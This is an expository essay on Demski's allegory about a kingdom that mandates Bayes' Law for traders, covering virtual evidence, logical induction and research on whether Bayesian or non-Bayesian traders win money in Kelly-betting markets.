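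Under the weakest version, the trader can register 7% together with his planned response to each division. This works for the calculations he thought of beforehand. But if he thinks of a quicker test in June, it won't be in the filing, and the Law forbids him to bet on its result.

### The numbers on the tree

The Fool finds a way to bet on other people's thinking while obeying the Law to the letter. His filing amounts to one instruction: if the number on the tree is x, his probability is x. Suppose the number for a grain shortage will be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. He could register the following:

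| Number on the tree | Probability of that number | Probability of that number and a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The last column adds up to 0.50, which is his probability of a shortage before he looks. If he finds 0.8 on the tree, he divides 0.24 by 0.30 and gets 80%. This is a correct Bayesian update on something he has observed, and any clerk can check it. The outcasts who posted the number may have got it from calibration charts, a long argument or a feeling about the sky. The filing doesn't include their reasons, so their hunches enter the Hall as evidence.

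Demski's essay describes a general version of this trick, which he calls virtual evidence. Virtual evidence stands in for whatever changed somebody's mind. One needs to specify only how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another, not what it was or how probable it was. In his example, two friends, a metallurgist and an anthropologist, examine an artefact that ancient aliens might have left. The metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin by 4 to 1, and the anthropologist's reading of the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two judgements are independent, together they favour Earth by 2 to 1. Someone who started at 3 to 1 for Earth should therefore move to 6 to 1, even without understanding how either friend reached a conclusion.

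The calculation also works backwards. A trader who goes from 50% to 70% on a hunch has moved from 1:1 odds to 7:3 odds. He can describe the hunch as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7:3, meaning that he was 7/3 times as likely to have it when a shortage was coming as when one wasn't. Suitable ratios exist for any change of mind that doesn't raise a probability from zero. This is why Demski says that "every update is a Bayesian update, with the right virtual evidence".

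*Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) describes a similar method for evidence to which a person had given no probability. They update as if they had given it one earlier and then followed Bayes' Law. A clerk in the Hall would reject this method, because the Law requires the probability to be in the filing before the evidence arrives. The tree solves this problem for the Fool because he can describe a number on a piece of paper in January, even though he can't yet describe next summer's hunches.

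Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, grants that one can make almost any change of belief look Bayesian by working backwards to suitable evidence and earlier probabilities. He finds this of little interest because people want an updating rule to guide them before they change their minds. The King has the same reason to be disappointed in the Fool's filing. He wanted the Law to improve the traders' reasoning, but the Fool's associates still reason as they always did, in a room the King's spies can't enter.

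### A defence of the classical view

A reader of *Radical Probabilism* who works with Bayesian methods thought Demski had attacked a straw man. Demski's classical Bayesian has to be certain of whatever he updates on, so he has trouble with a cloth seen in bad light or a doubtful report. The reader replied that a sensible Bayesian would update on the fact that he received the report, and allow for the ways it could be wrong.

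The reader's example was a neighbour who phones to say that a burglar alarm has gone off. Suppose the alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a burglary and on 1% of other nights. The neighbour phones 80% of the time when it sounds and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The probability of a call is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76

if there is a burglary, and

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 0.06

if there isn't. The call favours a burglary by about 13 to 1. Virtual evidence gives the same answer, though it needs only the ratio of 80 to 5. One can give the call a probability beforehand, so a trader could register all of this.

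Demski first answered that in the usual mathematics one can update only on events that already have a probability, and virtual evidence doesn't have one. He then agreed that one could add events such as "I received this much virtual evidence". But he thought Bayes' Law would still lose its central role, because people would no longer use it to work out their new probabilities. They would get those probabilities in some other way and then choose evidence to match.

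His real disagreement was about logical induction, where new prices come from a calculation that balances all the traders' orders. Often more than one set of prices would balance them. Nobody receives a message whose likelihood they could have looked up beforehand. One could update on the result of the balancing, but that result is already the new set of probabilities. The reader accepted that this case is different, and that Bayesian methods can fail when they include no hypothesis close to the truth. The reader still thought the essay's examples were unfair to Bayesians, which seems right for reports like the neighbour's. In the case of the Fool's tree, classical methods are also enough for the person reading the number, but not for the people who have to come up with it.

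### What is left for the Law to forbid

The Law excludes fewer forecasts than it appears to. Suppose a trader predicts each day whether the grain barge will be late. His rule is to say 30% on the first day, and after that 60% if the last barge was late and 20% if it wasn't. The probability that the first two barges are late and the third is on time is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072

He can do the same for all eight possible three-day records, and the results add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. If he registers it, Bayesian updates will produce exactly the forecasts his rule gives. This works for any rule that gives a probability for the next event after every possible record, even one based on the phases of the moon.

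The Law excludes traders who can't write down their rule in advance. Demski's example is someone who, on seeing a convincing proof of a very surprising mathematical claim, wouldn't know what to think and would have to consider it carefully. A farmer who finds an unfamiliar beetle in his wheat may be in the same position. He might estimate the damage well after a day in the field, but he couldn't have said beforehand how he would arrive at the estimate.

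The Law also excludes some traders who did write down their rule. The King needs to hear about a shortage months ahead, while he can still buy grain from his neighbours. A rule for the next day's weather does imply a probability for the October harvest, but to find it a trader may have to add up the probabilities of all the ways the season could go. If each of 180 days can be wet or dry, there are about 1.5 × 10^54 possible seasons. Some simple rules allow short cuts, but in general he will have to estimate the total. Next week he may find a better way to estimate it and want to change his price, although he has learned nothing new from the weather. The Law forbids this because the rule he filed in April already implied an exact probability, even though he had not worked it out.

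### Paperwork and the rigid machine

Another reader objected that the story mixes up two faults, forcing everyone to follow Bayes' Law and burdening them with paperwork. The traders of Estimor leave because the ordinance is burdensome, and equally long forms for some other method might have driven them out just as fast. Even the King of Ludos, explaining his cousin's mistake, complains of "the bureaucracy of Bayes".

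Demski agreed, and said the allegory would have been stronger if the two mistakes were more tightly connected. He said he had in mind two artificial intelligences, one whose code makes it rigidly Bayesian and one more flexible. The rigid program takes longer to run because it has to calculate an entirely coherent set of probabilities, and the paperwork stands for this slowness. It also discards useful components that aren't rigidly Bayesian, as the Hall throws out its uncertified traders. One such component, like the Fool's charts, corrects calibration errors but can't make predictions of its own. Demski offered to rewrite the story if he could find a way to meet the objection.

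The two faults are more closely connected than the objection suggests. If the King gave every trader a free clerk to fill in the forms, that would remove the burden of paperwork, but a trader who thought of a better test for primes in June still couldn't use it. If the clerks could also do any calculation instantly, the trader wouldn't need a better test. He would know from the start whether 1,000,003 was prime and what his weather rule implied for October, and Demski's main reason for wanting non-Bayesian updates would be gone. Instant calculation still wouldn't help the barge trader, because he left the true frequency out of his hypotheses.

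## Do traders who follow Bayes' Law win the money?

The King of Ludos would have enforced Kelly bets and let the market test Bayes' Law. Economists and computer scientists who have studied markets much like this one find that Bayesians can lose all their money to traders who learn in other ways, but also that full Kelly bets can make prices worse.

### A market of Kelly bettors

Clara and Tom are the only traders in a market on a grain shortage, and each has 50 coins. Clara thinks a shortage is 80% likely and Tom thinks it is 40% likely. At a price of 0.60, Clara's Kelly bet is half her wealth, so she spends 25 coins on 41.7 contracts that pay if there is a shortage. Tom's Kelly bet is a third of his wealth, so he spends 16.7 coins on 41.7 contracts that pay if there is no shortage, at 0.40 each. The two orders match, so the market price is 0.60, which is the average of their beliefs. *Learning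 Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when everyone makes full Kelly bets, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

If the shortage comes, Clara ends up with 66.7 coins and Tom with 33.3. Now imagine a Bayesian onlooker who at first thinks Clara's and Tom's probabilities are equally likely to be the right ones. After the shortage, Bayes' Law gives Clara's a probability of

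0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.667

which is exactly her share of the money. If there is no shortage, she has 25 coins, and the onlooker gives her 25%. In general, each bet multiplies a trader's wealth by the probability the trader gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave to it. This is Bayes' Law with shares of wealth in place of probabilities.

This works even if neither trader learns anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal money and held fixed beliefs, scattered between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the money was divided among the traders almost exactly as a Bayesian would have divided probability among 100 hypotheses.

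They also prove a limit on how much worse the market's forecasts can be than any trader's. Suppose a forecaster who gives probability p to what then happens receives a penalty of ln(1/p), so confident mistakes are penalized most. The market's total penalty never exceeds a given trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of the money. Clara starts with half the money, so her limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the number of bets or their outcomes. Her forecasts can't beat the market's by more than this because she would then own more money than there is.

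The traders who shocked the King by staking only 80% of the Kelly bet also have a better defence than the one they gave him. Staking a share λ of the Kelly bet is the same as making the full Kelly bet on a probability of

λ × own probability + (1 − λ) × price

so these traders act as if they gave the market's opinion a weight of 20%. That can be good Bayesian practice for someone who thinks his own belief rests on four times as many observations as the price does. Trusting the crowd often pays. In an online contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the simple average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. But caution changes the price too. When all the simulated traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly bet, recent outcomes counted for more than old ones, and the price kept fluctuating.

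### From Bayesian traders to logical induction

Under the Bayesian Law, each trader updates by Bayes' Law, and so does the market as a whole. The King of Ludos advises keeping the Bayesian market but letting traders change their minds however they like. Demski says this idea inspired the story. The traders still need probabilities that are coherent at any one time, but if Clara thinks for an evening and moves from 80% to 70%, she can bet at 70% the next day. The guarantee about the price still holds, because it compares the market with whatever forecasts she actually made.

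Logical induction doesn't require traders to have probabilities. A trader can be a rule that sells a little of every sentence priced near 0.90, without estimating which of them are false. The market therefore can't set its prices by averaging traders' beliefs.

Garrabrant and colleagues' procedure starts with a list of all efficiently computable trading rules. On day n, it takes the first n rules and scales down any order that could lose more than the rule's budget. It adds the orders together, giving less weight to rules further down the list, and treats the total as the order of one big trader. Then it searches for prices at which that trader could gain only a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the big trader would buy shares in a sentence at $0.40, the price has to rise until the trader stops buying or the price reaches $1.

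The permitted gain halves every day, so the big trader can never make more than about a dollar in total. If any rule on the list could make unlimited money at limited risk, the big trader would make unlimited money too, so no rule can. Rules that have made money can place larger orders, much as rich traders do in the Kelly market, but changes in their influence need not follow Bayes' Law.

### A Bayesian who loses at coin tossing

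Demski saw no reason to suspect that traders who followed Bayes' Law would come to dominate a Bayesian market with free traders, though he expected a fan of the law to raise that objection. An example with a coin is enough to show that he was right.

Two traders make Kelly bets on the tosses of a fair coin. One always gives heads a probability of 1/2. The other is a Bayesian who considers only two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time, and at first thinks them equally likely. Once heads are a few tosses ahead, he is almost sure of 2/3. Each head then multiplies his wealth, relative to the other trader's, by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each tail multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. One head and one tail together leave him with 8/9 of what he had. In logarithms, he loses

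½ × ln(9/8) ≈ 0.059

per toss. If tails get ahead, he switches to 1/3 and loses at the same rate. Suppose the traders start with 50 coins each and 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads. The Bayesian then has about 0.28 coins left.

However, the example doesn't show that some other method beats every Bayesian. The winner may be a Bayesian too, one who was certain from the start that the coin was fair. The loser could also have done much better with another prior. If he had included a fair coin as a third, equally likely possibility, his wealth could never have fallen below a third of his rival's. If he had thought every chance of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely, he would have had about an eighth of his rival's wealth after those 100 tosses, and about an eightieth after 10,000 tosses split evenly between heads and tails.

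### Which traders survive

Economists long expected Bayesians to drive all other traders out of the market. Massari (2025) says in *Under-reaction* that earlier work confirmed this for cases where the truth is among the Bayesian's hypotheses. He describes a 2005 paper by Alvaro Sandroni as an intermediate case. In that paper, the true process keeps changing, so a Bayesian can't learn it, but a version of a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald still holds. Wald's theorem is, roughly, that some Bayesian with a suitable prior can do at least as well as any other method.

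Massari drops the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. His two traders have the same hypotheses, see the same news and are equally patient about spending their money. One follows Bayes' Law, while the other works out the Bayesian update after each observation but moves only part of the way to it. Massari proves that, whatever happens, the Bayesian can't take all of the under-reacting trader's wealth. But the under-reacting trader takes all of the Bayesian's wealth if he under-reacts strongly enough and some mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than any single one.

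In his example the coin is again fair, and both traders consider biases of 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian becomes sure of 0.4, which is closer to the truth. The other trader moves only 20% of the way each time, so he never settles on either bias. His forecasts stay between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time, and in the long run he gets all the money. He also risks little, because if they start with equal wealth and think the two biases equally likely, he can never have less than 1/32 of what the Bayesian has, even if the true bias is 0.4.

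Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a similar learner outside any market, who reacts less and less as observations accumulate. His forecasts converge to the best available mixture of his hypotheses. A Bayesian's forecasts would too if he counted all the mixtures as hypotheses. But a learner who only discounts the strength of each piece of evidence ends up where the ordinary Bayesian does, so the advantage comes from continuing to mix the hypotheses rather than from caution in general.

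Mixing has a drawback, which one of their cases shows when adapted to the valley. Travellers report on a harvest in the next county, and two thirds of their reports are correct, but a trader believes that 90% are. If the harvest has failed, a Bayesian eventually becomes certain that it has. The cautious learner stops at about 71% confidence that it failed, because he then expects two thirds of the travellers to report a failure, which matches what he hears. He predicts the next report better than the Bayesian does but knows less about the harvest.

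No method wins in every market. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, ran markets with four traders who considered only probabilities of 30% and 80% for some event. One was a Bayesian, one under-reacted to new evidence, one averaged the under-reacting trader's last ten forecasts, and one was a forgetful Bayesian who used only the latest observation. When the true probability was 60%, the averaging trader ended up with all the money and the Bayesian lost money fastest. When it was 25%, everyone except the forgetful trader settled on 30% and survived. But when events tended to repeat, as wet weeks often follow wet weeks, the forgetful trader had nearly all the money within 100 rounds.

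Bottazzi and colleagues found that a trader can survive in all such markets if he uses Bayes' Law to weigh the other traders' forecasts. He then does by himself what Demski's Bayesian market does. He keeps up with the best of the other traders, however they reason, but he has to know how each of them makes forecasts.

In *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare Bayesians with "no-regret" learners, traders whose total shortfall against the best fixed way of betting in hindsight grows more slowly than the number of bets. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth drives out any learner whose shortfall keeps growing. If every hypothesis on the list is even slightly wrong, any no-regret learner drives the Bayesian out. A Bayesian with the truth on his list can also fail if he makes small random errors in weighing the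 evidence, because they stop his beliefs from settling.

These results can take a long time to appear. In one simulation, the true probability was 70% and the Bayesian's closest hypothesis was 80%. His rival was considering the right hypothesis but was slower to settle on it, so the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds. If a kingdom bet only on its yearly harvest, those rounds would take 10,000 years.

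The two kinds of trader also overlap. Easley and colleagues point out that one standard no-regret method makes exactly the same bets as a Bayesian who starts by treating all frequencies as equally likely. Massari accepts that his under-reacting trader is a Bayesian about whole sequences of outcomes, as is anyone with a fixed forecasting rule. But this Bayesian would need hypotheses so strange that the only way to find them is to run the under-reaction rule.

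He also answers the suggestion that the Bayesian should just add the mixtures to his list. With a longer list, the Bayesian learns more slowly if one of the original hypotheses is true, and a rival who under-reacts with the short list then drives him out of the market. A Bayesian is also certain that the truth is already on his list, so he sees no reason to lengthen it. These are good reasons for a trader to choose a simple non-Bayesian rule, and for a king to allow it.

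So Demski's conjecture holds, but mostly for a reason he didn't give. The Bayesians in these studies lose because of poor hypotheses or faulty updating, whereas he was thinking of logical uncertainty, which the studies leave out. To add it, suppose a market offers a series of contracts like the one on 1,000,003. One trader always says 7%. Another first tries dividing by 2, 3 and 5, and then says either 0 or 27%. The second trader gains about 0.10 in log wealth per contract, almost twice the rate in the coin example, though both have observed the same things. A Bayesian who had registered the three divisions in advance would do just as well.

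### Accurate prices and inaccurate traders

The other half of the King of Ludos's advice, to enforce Kelly bets, is harder to defend. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) considers two traders, one who always believes an event's probability is 0.3 and one who always believes it is 0.8, when the true probability is 0.6. With full Kelly bets, the trader at 0.8 ends up with all the money and the price settles at 0.8. With bets of 1% of that size, both survive in simulations, the trader at 0.3 with about 40% of the money and the trader at 0.8 with about 60%. The average price is then the correct 0.6, but only because the less accurate trader, the one at 0.3, still has money to bet and pulls the price down.

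He goes broke in the first market because he bets too much. At a price of 0.8, he is right to bet against the event, since that contract costs 0.2 and pays 40% of the time. But because he believes the event's probability is 0.3, he stakes 62.5% of his wealth, when the right stake is 25%. A win multiplies his wealth by 3.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.375, so with four wins in ten his wealth shrinks by about 8% a bet. His wealth grows if his stakes are a hundredth of the size.

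This is consistent with the guarantee of Beygelzimer and colleagues that the market will do nearly as well as its best trader, because the best trader here is wrong by 0.2. In Ludos, someone like the Fool would notice that events priced at 0.8 happen only 60% of the time, and would take the winner's money while correcting the price. Full Kelly bets therefore do less harm when calibration traders are free to enter the market. Still, the result of Kets and colleagues is another reason the King should have left his cautious traders alone.

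### Money as a judge of reasoning

One commenter on the story rejected judging methods by winnings. The commenter argued that Bayesians lose zero-sum games in the long run because Bayes' Law isn't designed for dealing with opponents, and that a method that wins such games may not be a good way for a group to form beliefs. The commenter called it futile to make Bayes' Law compulsory in a contest and said the kingdom needs mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Demski replied that compulsory Bayes' Law would be a bad idea even without the paperwork. He agreed that prediction markets aren't a perfect mechanism, but he considered it an advantage that they aren't bound by Bayes' Law, and he asked what the commenter would use instead.

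The commenter is right that the richest trader need not be a good guide, as the trader at 0.8 shows. The claim about Bayesians is too strong, since Bayesians whose hypotheses include the truth do win in the market of Easley and colleagues, although nobody there bluffs or tries to manipulate the price. The Kelly market is already an example of mechanism design, because its rules turn selfish bets into forecasts with a guaranteed quality. If a good forecaster sizes his bets badly, a worse one who makes Kelly bets may win the money and make the price less accurate. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore propose that markets offer Kelly betting as an option, which would help such forecasters without forcing anyone to use it.

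Another commenter objected to the King of Ludos's maxim that "money will flow from the unclever to the clever". The commenter wrote that money goes to those with the power to take it, and that only those who have that power fail to see this. Demski offered to add "on an even playing field", though he thought it fitting that a king would leave those words out. He told another reader that he was talking about betting markets, not society.

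The amendment is needed even for betting markets. Unequal starting wealth matters least, because in the coin game a trader who begins with 1 coin against a Bayesian's 9,999 catches up after about 160 tosses. Patience matters more, and Massari gives his traders equal patience because the market would otherwise favour whoever saves the most. All these models also assume that nobody can change the rules or confiscate the winnings, but the King of Estimor changed the rules twice because the Fool was profiting from them.
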